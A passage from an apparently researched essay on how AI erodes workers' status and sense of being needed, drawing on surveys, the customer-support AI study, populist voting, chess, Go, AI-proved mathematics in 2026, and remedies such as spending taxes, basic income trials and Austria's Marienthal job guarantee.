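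Fear of losing income is the main rival explanation for nearly all such findings. *Corporate sustainability and artificial intelligence-enabled workforce transformation*, a survey of employees, linked an increase of one standard deviation in anxiety about AI to an increase of 0.59 in job insecurity. A survey that measures only anxiety about AI will therefore probably pick up a good deal of worry about pay.

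Some evidence suggests that people's sense of their relative position matters too. Young Chinese workers who thought technology might displace them had poorer mental health, according to *Perceived risk of technological displacement and mental health among young workers*. Their expectations of unemployment accounted for part of the association. Feeling worse off than others also accounted for part of it, even when the analysis included expected unemployment and pessimism about their families' future. But people who feel worse off than others may be thinking of income rather than respect, and depression can make people gloomy about both their rank and their job.

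Other researchers argue that AI threatens workers' sense of who they are. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* treats the prospect of replacement as a threat to identity that leads people to withdraw at work. *The dark side of GenAI in the workplace* argues that generative AI not only overloads employees but also makes them feel less competent, because it performs tasks that used to mark them as experts. Feeling less competent lowers workers' self-regard, but not necessarily their standing. There is also fairly little research on these threats. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of the dangers of AI at work, counted 27 studies of threats to workers' sense of self and identity, 13 of them primary research, compared with 99 on stress and fatigue from more intense work.

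### When AI helps weaker workers catch up

Records of people's work provide firmer evidence that AI can help less skilled workers catch up with experts, who might lose standing as a result. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents while a company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less skilled agents solved about 30% more, and the quality of their work improved. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant had learned from records of earlier conversations, so it could pass on some of the best agents' methods to the others.

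Suppose an expert solves three problems an hour and a novice solves two. If the assistant makes the novice 30% faster and does nothing for the expert, the novice now solves 2.6. The expert still ranks first, but the expert's lead has shrunk from 50% to about 15%. The smaller lead doesn't affect the expert's status in a model where only rank matters, but it does if people care about how far ahead the expert is.

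A smaller lead also makes the ranking less stable. If each agent's monthly average varied through luck with a standard deviation of 0.4 problems an hour, the novice would beat the expert in about 4% of months before the assistant arrives and about 24% afterwards. A manager looking at a monthly league table might reasonably conclude that experience no longer matters much.

This need not affect the expert's pay, at least at first. An agent on a fixed hourly wage earns the same whether the novice solves two problems or 2.6. But novices may also bring the expert fewer questions, as junior engineers did at Anthropic, and the expert would then lose deference as well as some of the lead. In time the company might also stop paying extra for experience, which would reduce the expert's income.

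The study did not measure what colleagues thought of the experts, so their loss of standing is an inference. It did find that customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often, so agents seem to have gained some respect from customers, which need not have come at other agents' expense. The assistant was an early one that only suggested text. A system that handles whole conversations could eliminate both the jobs and the ranking of workers within them, and one that rewards skill in directing AI could widen the gaps between workers instead of narrowing them.

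Technology can also lower the rank people expect to reach. Brookings' *Robotization and occupational mobility* argues that workers who keep their jobs may find it harder to move into better-paid or higher-ranked ones, and that the resulting anxiety may help explain why people often worry about robots more than job-loss figures would predict. A support agent who hoped to become a team leader has less chance of promotion when the company decides it needs fewer team leaders, even if the agent's current job stays the same. Promotion brings both pay and respect, so it is hard to know which the agent would miss more.

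### Occupational decline and populist voting

Political scientists have looked for evidence of lost standing in how people vote. In several rich countries, workers exposed to automation have turned towards right-wing populist parties, many of which do not favour more generous welfare. If automation harmed workers only by reducing their incomes, it should lead them to support parties that promise more redistribution. Jacobs also cites research in which welfare payments did little to prevent the shift towards right-wing populists.

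Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The politics of social status*, proposed that anxiety about status connects economic and cultural change to votes for right-wing populist parties. In surveys from 20 developed democracies that asked people where they stood in society, those who placed themselves lower were more likely to support these parties. In many of these countries, the self-reported status of men without a college education had fallen since 1987 relative to that of other people.

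These are people's own judgements of their position, which may differ from what others think of them. Income influences such judgements, so the association with voting could reflect hardship. Supporting populists could also lower people's sense of their status, because populist politicians often tell their supporters that the rest of society looks down on them. Even if status affects votes, automation is only one possible cause of lower status. Gidron and Hall thought that cultural changes had also lowered these men's relative status.

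In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) followed individual workers in three rich democracies to try to separate the political effects of relative decline from those of poverty. He concentrated on people in shrinking semi-skilled routine occupations, such as clerks and machine operators. Support for right-wing populists came from workers who felt their standing was falling relative to others, rather than from those who had become poor. Many of these supporters still had their routine jobs.

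This is the best political evidence for an effect of standing, because these voters had not become poor. But fear of becoming poor could also explain their votes. A clerk whose colleagues leave and aren't replaced has good reason to worry about next year's salary. A clerk whose pay has stayed the same while other people's has risen may also be reacting to lost relative income rather than lost respect. The failure of welfare payments to win these voters back is also ambiguous, because benefits usually replace only part of a lost wage and people who still have their jobs don't receive them.

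In Jacobs's survey, which asked about both motives and voting, status-driven workers who felt threatened by AI were not especially likely to support right-wing populists. This counts against the theory that threatened status drives people to such parties. Status-driven workers were about as likely as any other group to support a right-wing or populist party, and expecting AI to replace their own job made no detectable difference. Those who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were less likely to support such a party. For each standard deviation of expected harm, the odds were about 13% lower among status-driven workers and 18% lower among intrinsic workers.

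Jacobs found more support for the theory in other political attitudes. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry also expected it to be bad for national politics. This association was slightly stronger among status-driven workers, who valued work for reasons besides pay, than among transactional workers (0.48 standard deviations compared with 0.41). Workers answered both questions by rating AI from very positive to very negative, so a general dislike of AI would produce much of the association.

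The results on voting don't refute the earlier research. White-collar workers were more likely than manual and service workers to expect AI to replace them within ten years (40% versus 29%), and graduates in the survey were less likely to support right-wing populists whatever they thought of AI. The survey also measured expectations at one point in time, whereas Kurer followed workers whose occupations were already in decline.

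## Fields where machines overtook the best people: chess, Go and mathematics

Most of the workers in these surveys were guessing about machines that had not yet overtaken them. Machines have been better than the best people at chess since around the turn of the century, at Go since 2016 and at mathematics since 2026. Each field is a single case, and nobody can know what would have happened to chess without computers. But in chess and Go, enough time has passed to see what happened to the players after machines overtook them.

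### Chess

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, without losing a game. The gap is now too wide for a serious match. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, while the best chess programs are rated above 3600. Programs are rated on a separate scale, but if the two scales matched, Carlsen could expect to score fewer than two points in 100 games against one of them.

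Losing to Deep Blue did not lower Kasparov's rank among people. He was still the highest-rated human player when he retired in 2005.

Millions of people have taken up chess online even though a phone plays it better than the world champion. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. These figures don't show that engines helped chess grow, because many accounts are inactive and the pandemic and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit* brought in a lot of new players.

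Prize money at the top has not grown in the same way. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, worth about $7.2 million in 2024 dollars. When Gukesh Dommaraju won the world title from Ding Liren in 2024, the prize fund was $2.5 million, almost two-thirds less in real terms. Engines are an unlikely cause, since the 1990 match was the last in a famous Soviet rivalry for the title. New events have also appeared, such as a $1.5 million chess tournament at the 2025 Esports World Cup.

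The human ranking survived partly because organisers bar engines from human contests. They ban phones from the playing hall and often scan players for hidden devices. The ban helps because spectators care more about which person will win than about the quality of the chess. Few people watch the online tournaments where engines play each other, although the standard is far higher than in any human match.

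Grandmasters did lose their standing as the authorities on which move was best. Before engines were strong, a player whose game stopped overnight could have a team of grandmasters analyse it until morning. Organisers dropped these overnight breaks in the 1990s because computers had made them pointless. Now a beginner with a phone can see that a champion has blundered. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move, suffered most. Nobody can supervise players at home for months, so its international federation allows engines. Most games between its top players end in draws, and few chess fans could name its champion.

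### Go

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player again, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In a 2024 interview with The New York Times, he said he had stopped enjoying the game. He also said people used to be in awe of creativity and originality in Go, but much of that had disappeared since AI arrived.

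Lee gave probably the clearest account by any expert of a machine as a rival. Lost income does not explain his reaction, because AlphaGo could not enter his tournaments or take his prizes. He described losing rank, other people's admiration and enjoyment, and only the first two concern standing. However, he had other reasons to leave professional Go. He was in a long dispute with the Korean professional association, and younger Koreans had already overtaken him.

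Most Go professionals kept playing, and they got better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program stronger than any person to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' decisions improved markedly after AI surpassed them. They also played more new moves, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years. Because the researchers used a program to measure quality, some of the improvement may come from memorising openings that the program rates highly.

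Even if every player improves, they cannot all rise in rank. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that younger professionals gained more from AI than older ones, so AI also changed how players ranked against each other. Go players can now earn admiration for playing like a computer. Fans of Shin Jin-seo, who became the dominant player of the following years, gave him a nickname that combines his surname with the Korean for artificial intelligence, because his moves so often match the computer's.

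It is hard to tell how AlphaGo affected participation in Go. The number of players in Japan had been falling for decades before 2016, so a further decline there would be weak evidence of AI's effect.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics changed in months rather than years. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's page on unsolved problems to count how many famous problems were solved each year. About three a year were solved from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 were solved in 2026 by the end of November, all with AI. The table lists some of the main results.

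| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open for 80 years |
| July | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra with Claude |
| 8 September | OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid |
| 6 October | OpenAI released 372 papers, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science |
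| October | OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard some logic problems are |
| November | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that the fluid equations can break down even without an outside force |
| 20 November | Alpöge, again with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed |
| 23 November | Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem |
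| 24 November | OpenAI proved that the exponent measuring how hard it is to multiply large matrices is exactly 9/4 |

Some researchers spent years on problems that others then solved with AI. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. Their nine-year-old son teased her for having been "cooked" by a robot. Seven weeks later, three computer scientists solved a problem about networks on which she had spent about two more years. According to Aaronson, they credited the main ideas entirely to AI and had checked and simplified the argument themselves.

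Mathematicians still do part of the work. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, divides problem solving into five stages. These are finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. He argues that AI is making proofs abundant where they used to be scarce, while the later stages are still slow and done by people.

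The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean confirmed it the next day. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) says that it would run to about 60,000 pages if written out for people.

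People still have plenty to do, but mathematicians have traditionally looked down on much of this work. Tao notes that they regard refereeing as less prestigious than proving theorems. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, a guide for students, Aougab (2026) complains that the profession has never really abandoned G. H. Hardy's opinion that exposition is for "second-rate minds". Aougab adds that solving the last step of a major open problem used to determine who got to judge the importance of everyone else's work. If machines now take that step, mathematicians lose both the task and the achievement they were ranked by.

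The prestige of a proof has already fallen. Howlett writes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that a few months before AI produced three results around July, any one of them would have been enough to win a young mathematician a coveted tenure-track job. On a panel in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that an AI that solves only 1% of 1,000 open problems still yields ten good papers. Ten good papers a year used to make an excellent career. Salaries and the number of posts change much more slowly, so it is too early to say how the breakthroughs have affected mathematicians' pay.

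### A survey of early-career mathematicians

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 people from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest postdoctoral researchers. Of the 266 who answered a question about how their likelihood of staying in academic mathematics had changed over the previous couple of months, 186 (69.9%) said it had decreased.

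The question behind that figure did not ask how much the probability had fallen, so someone who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who decided to leave. It also did not mention AI, although the rest of the survey did. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, told Quanta Magazine's panel that cuts to science funding were already happening in the United States, with AI as a pretext. Some respondents may have had those cuts in mind. Invitations spread through department mailing lists and group chats, which may have attracted the most worried people. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check".

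The survey closed on 8 October, and almost everyone had answered before OpenAI's release on 6 October. They therefore knew about the September result on fluid flow, but not about those on the Unique Games Conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis. If AI was the main cause of their doubts, the share would probably be higher now.

The written answers are more informative about standing than the percentage. One respondent worried that papers written before AI were now "cheapened", because a machine could probably reproduce many of them at the first attempt. A later machine can make these papers look less impressive, but they were still needed when they appeared. Another asked how hiring committees would know who was clever once AI could replicate a candidate's papers, and noted that senior researchers had proved their expertise before the machines arrived.

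A third respondent had published write-ups of proofs that AI discovered. The write-ups were good for the respondent's CV, "but I am not proud of them". Since they improved the respondent's job prospects, fear for income cannot explain the complaint. The designers who became less proud of their own games after watching an AI make one reacted similarly. But neither reaction clearly shows a loss of standing, since colleagues who read the CV may be as impressed as ever.

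The most direct report of lost standing came from a respondent whose professors had several times given them AI-generated proofs to check. They found this insulting because it downgraded them from collaborator to "machine checker". They still had the same position, presumably at the same pay, but felt that the professors now saw the role as lower.

### Why a theorem is different from a game

An engine, however well it plays chess, cannot supply a contest between two people. A theorem, by contrast, is useful to people who neither know nor care who proved it. Yates notes that mathematicians had published hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". All of them became unconditional on 20 November, just as they would have if a person had found the proof.

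A machine needs an invitation to enter a tournament, but OpenAI published 372 papers without one. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group critical of AI companies, complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) compared the complaint to Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all his strange new identities. The comparison is fair, and it explains why mathematicians cannot protect their ranking as chess players did, since machines kept out of a contest can still supply the answers.

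Some contests in mathematics resemble chess. AI systems can now get perfect scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, but teenagers still compete, and a medal still shows that a person can solve hard problems unaided in an exam hall. Research is a race to be first, so a machine's result can make a person's work obsolete overnight, which can't happen to a chess player's preparation when a machine wins a tournament. Landymore reports that another mathematician had been working on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a decade and had to release it early because of Anthropic's announcement.

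Mathematicians could set up a separate ranking for unaided human work, but it would be hard to police because a proof may take years of work at home, whereas a chess game takes a few hours in one room. Correspondence chess, which is also played at home, has the same problem. Nobody would need the winner's theorem if a machine had already proved it, though the contest could still train and entertain people.

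Some mathematicians value a proof partly for its author, so the contrast between games and theorems is not absolute. Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, quotes a colleague, Josephine Yu, who marvels at the human brains behind the papers she reads and would not buy an album of AI-generated songs from her favourite band. For readers like her, a human proof carries something like the premium on human-made goods. Baker expects people to keep doing mathematics for the same reason they still play chess. That seems right about mathematics as a pastime, but mathematics, unlike chess, has almost no paying spectators.

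People who pose good questions may also keep their standing when machines answer them. In November AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had published in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, joked that readers should listen to him more because his prediction had been right. The proof made him look better in this case. But conjectures also lose prestige if AI learns to propose better ones, and Baker thinks it will soon be at least as creative as the most creative people.

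### Fear for jobs, lost standing and no longer being needed

Many of the worries mathematicians report are about employment. One survey respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a $40,000 postdoctoral post. In September Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told students at the University of California, Berkeley, that they might graduate into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that they responded with anger and frustration. The students may have feared losing an income, a respected career or the chance to do work they love, and their anger alone doesn't show which.

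Tenured professors provide a better test because their pay is fairly safe. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that if he ever proved another theorem, he expected it to be only for enjoyment or to teach someone something, not "because I'm actually needed to prove it". This is close to a pure case of no longer being needed, and it fits Gans's model, in which a capable machine reduces the difference a worker makes even if the worker carries on. Aaronson also called human mathematicians "dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems. This is a loss of rank for mathematicians as a group relative to machines, and it does not change his rank among mathematicians.

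Baker thinks his colleagues are pessimistic mainly because they value the sense of illumination that comes from proving something new, and losing that would be a loss of meaning. He also lists their community, their teaching and their position as curators of a body of knowledge thousands of years old. That position is partly about standing, since others come to a curator for guidance. Few of these established mathematicians say that others respect them less. They may be reluctant to admit that they mind, or their reputations may be safe because they earned them before 2026.

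Some younger mathematicians distinguish between losing their jobs and losing what makes the work worthwhile. One survey respondent was less worried about getting a tenure-track job than about what value they would bring to it five or ten years later. That respondent could keep the income and the title and still fear not being needed. Another expected mathematicians to keep reporting for work and hiring each other for a while, but doubted that the job would be fun if nobody could prove anything that an AI couldn't.

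Mathematicians' jobs could well outlast the prestige of their research, perhaps by decades. Baker points out that most universities employ so many mathematicians because so many undergraduates take mathematics classes. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, estimates that the whole US academic research community in mathematics is roughly 8,000 people, so few that he does not take seriously the complaint that society wastes money on them. He treats that complaint separately from the one about prestige.

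AI is also changing how mathematicians rank among themselves. One respondent who avoided AI to learn properly saw other students publish more and feared that they would look better to employers. Of the 181 respondents who said how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves. Another respondent feared a struggle between those who could and couldn't afford the best models. Even people who avoid AI may lose credit for their work, and one feared for their reputation because others now assume that everyone uses it.

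Aougab says MathOverflow, a website where researchers answer one another's questions, intimidates beginners so much that many would rather ask ChatGPT. On this account, mathematicians, unlike the senior engineer at Anthropic, drove some of the questions away themselves by being unpleasant to people who asked.

### Mathematicians who welcome the change

Many mathematicians are more hopeful. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, found the community's responses on two mathematics blogs generally positive and encouraging. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, call the growth in knowledge extremely exciting and expect the profession to move away from an "ownership culture" centred on who proved what first.

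In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) argues that AI will increase the need for human mathematicians. He recalls fellow students who gave up on research because others understood new ideas so much faster, and predicts that every mathematician will now learn how that feels. But if an AI designed an enormous fusion power plant on principles no person had thought of, Sahai would want communities of people to understand why it works before anyone built it, and that would take far more mathematicians than exist today. This work would make mathematicians feel needed again, if somebody paid for it. One survey respondent found it hard to imagine anyone funding the explanation of proofs on a large scale, and suspected that the idea came mainly from people who already had tenure.

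In a later essay, *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, Karthik, Sahai and Xue (2026) ask why the value of mathematics to the people who do it should depend on being better at it "than someone or something else". They think mathematicians had already come to see themselves as collections of productive abilities, measured by publications and awards, and that AI only exposed the problem. A machine's success need not make the work less meaningful to anyone who can stop caring about being better than others. This attitude does not help with hiring, because a committee with 100 applicants for one post still has to rank them.

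Some of the survey's respondents already think this way. One, who said "I just wanted to know", was fairly relaxed about AI because pushing the frontier forward had never been the main point. Another saw no reason to quit mathematics because AI did it better, and attributed this view partly to being a relatively mediocre mathematician. Someone who never expected to be the best has less rank to lose to a machine, which fits the finding by Anderson and colleagues that people with high status react most strongly to threats against it. Lee Sedol, who had been the best at Go, found it much harder to accept being second to a machine.

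## Taxes, cash and guaranteed jobs as remedies

Some mathematicians have learned not to mind being outperformed by machines. A government cannot make people feel that way, but it can tax the spending they use to compete for rank, send them money, or offer them jobs. Governments and charities have tried versions of all three, mostly for other reasons, so there is much better evidence about the effects on income and work than on respect.

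### Frank's tax on spending

Frank would replace the income tax with a progressive tax on household spending. Households would report their income and savings and pay tax on the difference above an allowance, so they would not need to keep receipts.

Suppose a household can spend $30,000 a year tax-free and pays a 20% tax on any spending above that. If it earns $100,000 and saves $10,000, the remaining $90,000 covers $80,000 of spending and $10,000 of tax on the $50,000 above the allowance. If it saves another $6,000, its spending falls by only $5,000, because its tax falls by $1,000.

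The tax rate would rise with spending. At a rate of 100%, a rich family with $200,000 for a house extension could afford $100,000 of building work, and the government would receive the other $100,000. If equally rich neighbours also built half as much, every house would keep its rank on the street. Families who cared only about how their house compared with others would lose nothing, but those who wanted a big room for its own sake would get a smaller one.

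This tax can affect only one of the four channels, reordering among people, and only the part that works through income. If AI makes a few households very rich and others spend more to keep up, a steep tax would weaken the pressure to do so. Nobody would rise in rank, but families in the middle would have more money left for other things. The tax would not restore the reputation a translator has lost to a machine.

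India and Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, introduced taxes on personal spending in the late 1950s on the advice of the economist Nicholas Kaldor. The taxes raised little money and both countries soon abandoned them. In 1995 US senators Sam Nunn and Pete Domenici proposed a progressive tax on income minus savings, but Congress never passed it. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a tax changes how people feel about their relative standing.

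The tax would raise money, but the switch from taxing income to taxing spending would hurt retired people, who have already paid income tax on their savings and would be taxed again when they spent them. With AI, the tax could also help eliminate respected roles even as it reduced showy spending. A billionaire who bought data centres instead of yachts would pay no tax on that money, even if the data centres then replaced workers.

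### Luxury taxes and the objections to both

People might respond to a tax by competing in ways it doesn't cover, such as comparing fortunes instead of houses or pushing their children to study longer. Frank can reply that the tax would still be useful if the new contests wasted less than the old ones. Competing to save the most would at least fund investment. But competing over children's marks may be worse than competing over cars, and no tax on spending would cover the hours children spend studying.

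This objection is more damaging to taxes on particular luxuries. In 1991 the United States introduced a 10% tax on the part of the price above $100,000 for boats, $30,000 for cars, and $10,000 for furs and jewellery. A buyer paid $2,000 in tax on a $50,000 car but none on a $50,000 kitchen. Boatbuilders blamed the tax for lost jobs, although a recession had also reduced demand. Congress repealed it in 1993 for everything except cars.

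Luxury taxes also require officials to decide which goods are positional. Someone may buy a large car to show off or to transport five children. Frank's tax needs no list of positional goods because it is based on the assumption that extra spending by people who already spend a lot is mostly competitive. That is probably true of a third house but not of expensive surgery, so the tax would need some exemptions.

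A luxury tax on some goods might leave buyers no worse off. Yew-Kwang Ng considered goods that people value for their price in *Diamonds Are a Government's Best Friend* (1987). If someone wants a ring that everyone knows cost $10,000, a 100% tax means that the ring contains $5,000 of diamond and the government receives the other $5,000, but the buyer is just as satisfied. Such a tax would be an excellent source of revenue, but it would not reduce what people spend on display.

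The most basic objection is that envy is a poor reason to tax anyone. If neighbours' resentment were enough to justify a tax, governments might have to tax even happy marriages. Besides his point about parents who need houses near good schools, Frank uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. When ice hockey players could choose, they played without helmets because a bare head gave them a slight advantage, but they would vote for a rule that made everyone wear one. They wanted the rule because the contest was dangerous and left nobody ahead, not because they envied each other.

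Those parents are in a similar position, but someone who simply resents an AI developer's wealth is not. The case for the tax is therefore more convincing where people compete for access to something useful than where they care only about standing.

### What happened when people received cash

Technology executives have proposed ways to share the gains from AI. Mureithi (2026) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that Sam Altman of OpenAI wants people to own a share of the productivity that AI generates, while Elon Musk favours a "Universal High Income" from the government. Altman's interest also led to a large trial of basic income. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

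*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which the research organisation OpenResearch ran in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 randomly chosen people received $1,000 a month without conditions, and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40 when they joined. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900 a year, which the larger payment raised by about 40%. About 96% of participants answered the final survey, an unusually high share.

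Recipients reported higher wellbeing than the control group in the first year, but not in the second or third. They worked one to two fewer hours a week, and the share working or looking for work fell by 3.9 percentage points. Their partners cut their working hours by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. Recipients spent the largest share of the time they gained on leisure.

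Cash could in principle help people find more respected work by letting them wait for a better job or start a business. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients were more interested in starting a business, but found no clear increase in the number who did. They also asked detailed questions about job quality and could rule out even a small average improvement.

Few of the recipients' neighbours received the money, so the payments raised recipients' relative as well as absolute income. Even so, the gain in wellbeing did not last, which weakens the case that cash could make up for lost standing. But the first year fell during the pandemic, when extra money may have been especially reassuring. The recipients were also young people on low incomes, and presumably few were experts whom machines had outperformed. A former translator with a mortgage might gain much more from $1,000 a month, if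 only because it could help them keep their house.

Results on employment were broadly similar in other American trials. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, the share of recipients in work rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, it fell by 3.2 points. The larger trials deserve more weight, because half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer. The trial with the most recipients, in Los Angeles, paid 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year, but lost contact with 55% of its participants.

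Cash does more in poorer countries. A meta-analysis of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries found that unconditional payments improved psychological wellbeing and increased work, according to the abstract reproduced in Knight (2026), *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*. These effects may have little to do with standing. People may use the money to buy tools or livestock, and a payment that lifts a family out of hunger will almost certainly make it feel better.

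More recent pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area paid about $1,300 a month for a year. A reporter who followed recipients told Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) that they spent the money on "little things" that made a great difference to their lives. Some of these may have affected their standing, since a parent who can pay for a child's school trip avoids the embarrassment of refusing. An anecdote cannot show how often that happens.

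### Equal payments, rank and stigma

Suppose one person earns $20,000 and another earns $80,000, and the government pays each of them $12,000 out of a 24% tax on income. The first ends up with $27,200 and the second with $72,800, so the richer person now has 2.7 times as much as the poorer one instead of four times. The poorer person has gained some standing if people care about the size of the gap, but not if they care only about rank, because the richer person still comes first.

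The payment also doesn't give anyone a role. People respect a nurse partly because the nurse can help them, but receiving $12,000 a year doesn't make a person useful to others. Equal payments can therefore soften the effects of changes in income rank, but they affect the other three channels only if recipients use the money to do something that others value. Chan and colleagues call purely material measures such as basic income "valuable but highly insufficient".

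A payment to everyone may still damage standing less than a payment to people displaced by AI. The targeted payment would show that a machine had replaced its recipients, whereas a payment to everyone would reveal nothing about any of them. The Germans who became more satisfied when they moved from unemployment to a pension provide indirect support, because most people regard a pension as earned.

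Targeted benefits can also cause resentment by changing how people rank by income. If a worker on $16,000 receives a $6,000 benefit and a neighbour on $20,000 does not qualify, the worker ends up with $2,000 more than the neighbour. An opinion article from BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, argues that a universal payment avoids this. Many governments already prevent it by reducing benefits gradually as income rises, but people then keep less of each extra dollar they earn.

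The American pilots cannot settle the question of stigma because they paid only selected groups, mostly people on low incomes. A better trial would pay everyone in some towns and only displaced workers in others, then ask residents what they thought of the recipients.

A universal payment of $12,000 a year to about 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion, whereas paying the same amount only to five million displaced workers would cost $60 billion. Recipients would pay much of the $3.2 trillion back in tax, so the net cost would be lower, but tax rates would still have to rise a great deal.

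### The job guarantee in Marienthal

If people miss having a role, a government could offer them one. In October 2020 Lower Austria's public employment service began guaranteeing a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl. The municipality includes Marienthal, where Jahoda and her colleagues had studied unemployment in the 1930s. The programme ran until March 2024 with a budget of €7.4 million.

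Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme so that they could evaluate it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). They sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one of each pair to start about four months earlier than the other. Both groups began with about eight weeks of training. Participants could then take a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or work for a new social enterprise, which restored furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. The jobs paid the minimum wage for the occupation, about €1,500 a month for full-time work in 2020. People could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but everyone who received an offer after the training accepted it.

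In February 2021 the early group had jobs and the late group did not. On scales from 0 to 1, wellbeing averaged 0.73 in the early group and 0.58 in the late group. An index combining the benefits on Jahoda's list with freedom from financial strain was 0.11 higher in the early group.

The results on standing are mixed. Members of the early group were more likely to say that they were important to their friends and that their friends valued their company. They averaged 0.75 on this measure, compared with 0.62 in the late group, though only 43 people answered and the difference is barely statistically significant. But the job had no detectable effect on social status, which Kasy and Lehner measured by asking people where they stood on a social ladder, whether their status had changed and whether they expected it to change. The early group averaged 0.59 and the late group 0.60, though with so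 few people the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.12 to a rise of about 0.09.

The result is different when participants are compared with unemployed people in similar towns without a guarantee, whose status averaged only 0.50 in 2021. A year later, when both groups in Gramatneusiedl had been able to start work, participants averaged 0.61 and people in the other towns 0.47. Kasy and Lehner suggest that the late group's status had already risen in 2021 because its members expected to have a job soon. That is plausible, especially as one of the three questions was about the future. But people were not randomly assigned to towns, and only about a third of those approached in the other towns answered, compared with about three-quarters in Gramatneusiedl. Respondents in Gramatneusiedl and the other towns may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

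Even if the rise in status is real, respect may not explain all of it. Participants' monthly income rose by about €390, and the wording of the ladder question placed people with the least money and no job at the bottom. The experiment with Rohingya refugees separated work from income better because it compared a job with an equal cash payment.

Over its full length, the programme cost the state €1,092 a month per participant, 28% more than the €850 spent on similar people in the ordinary benefit system in the other towns. Some of the difference returned as taxes and social insurance contributions. The guarantee nearly eliminated long-term unemployment in the municipality, and there was no sign that it pushed other residents out of work.

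These results come from one small place during the pandemic. Most participants had been out of work for years and may have reacted differently from a programmer who lost a prestigious job last month. A few dozen people can also find useful projects more easily than a few million can, since a town benefits from its first public vegetable garden, but the twentieth would probably only keep people busy.

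### Whether a created job keeps its prestige

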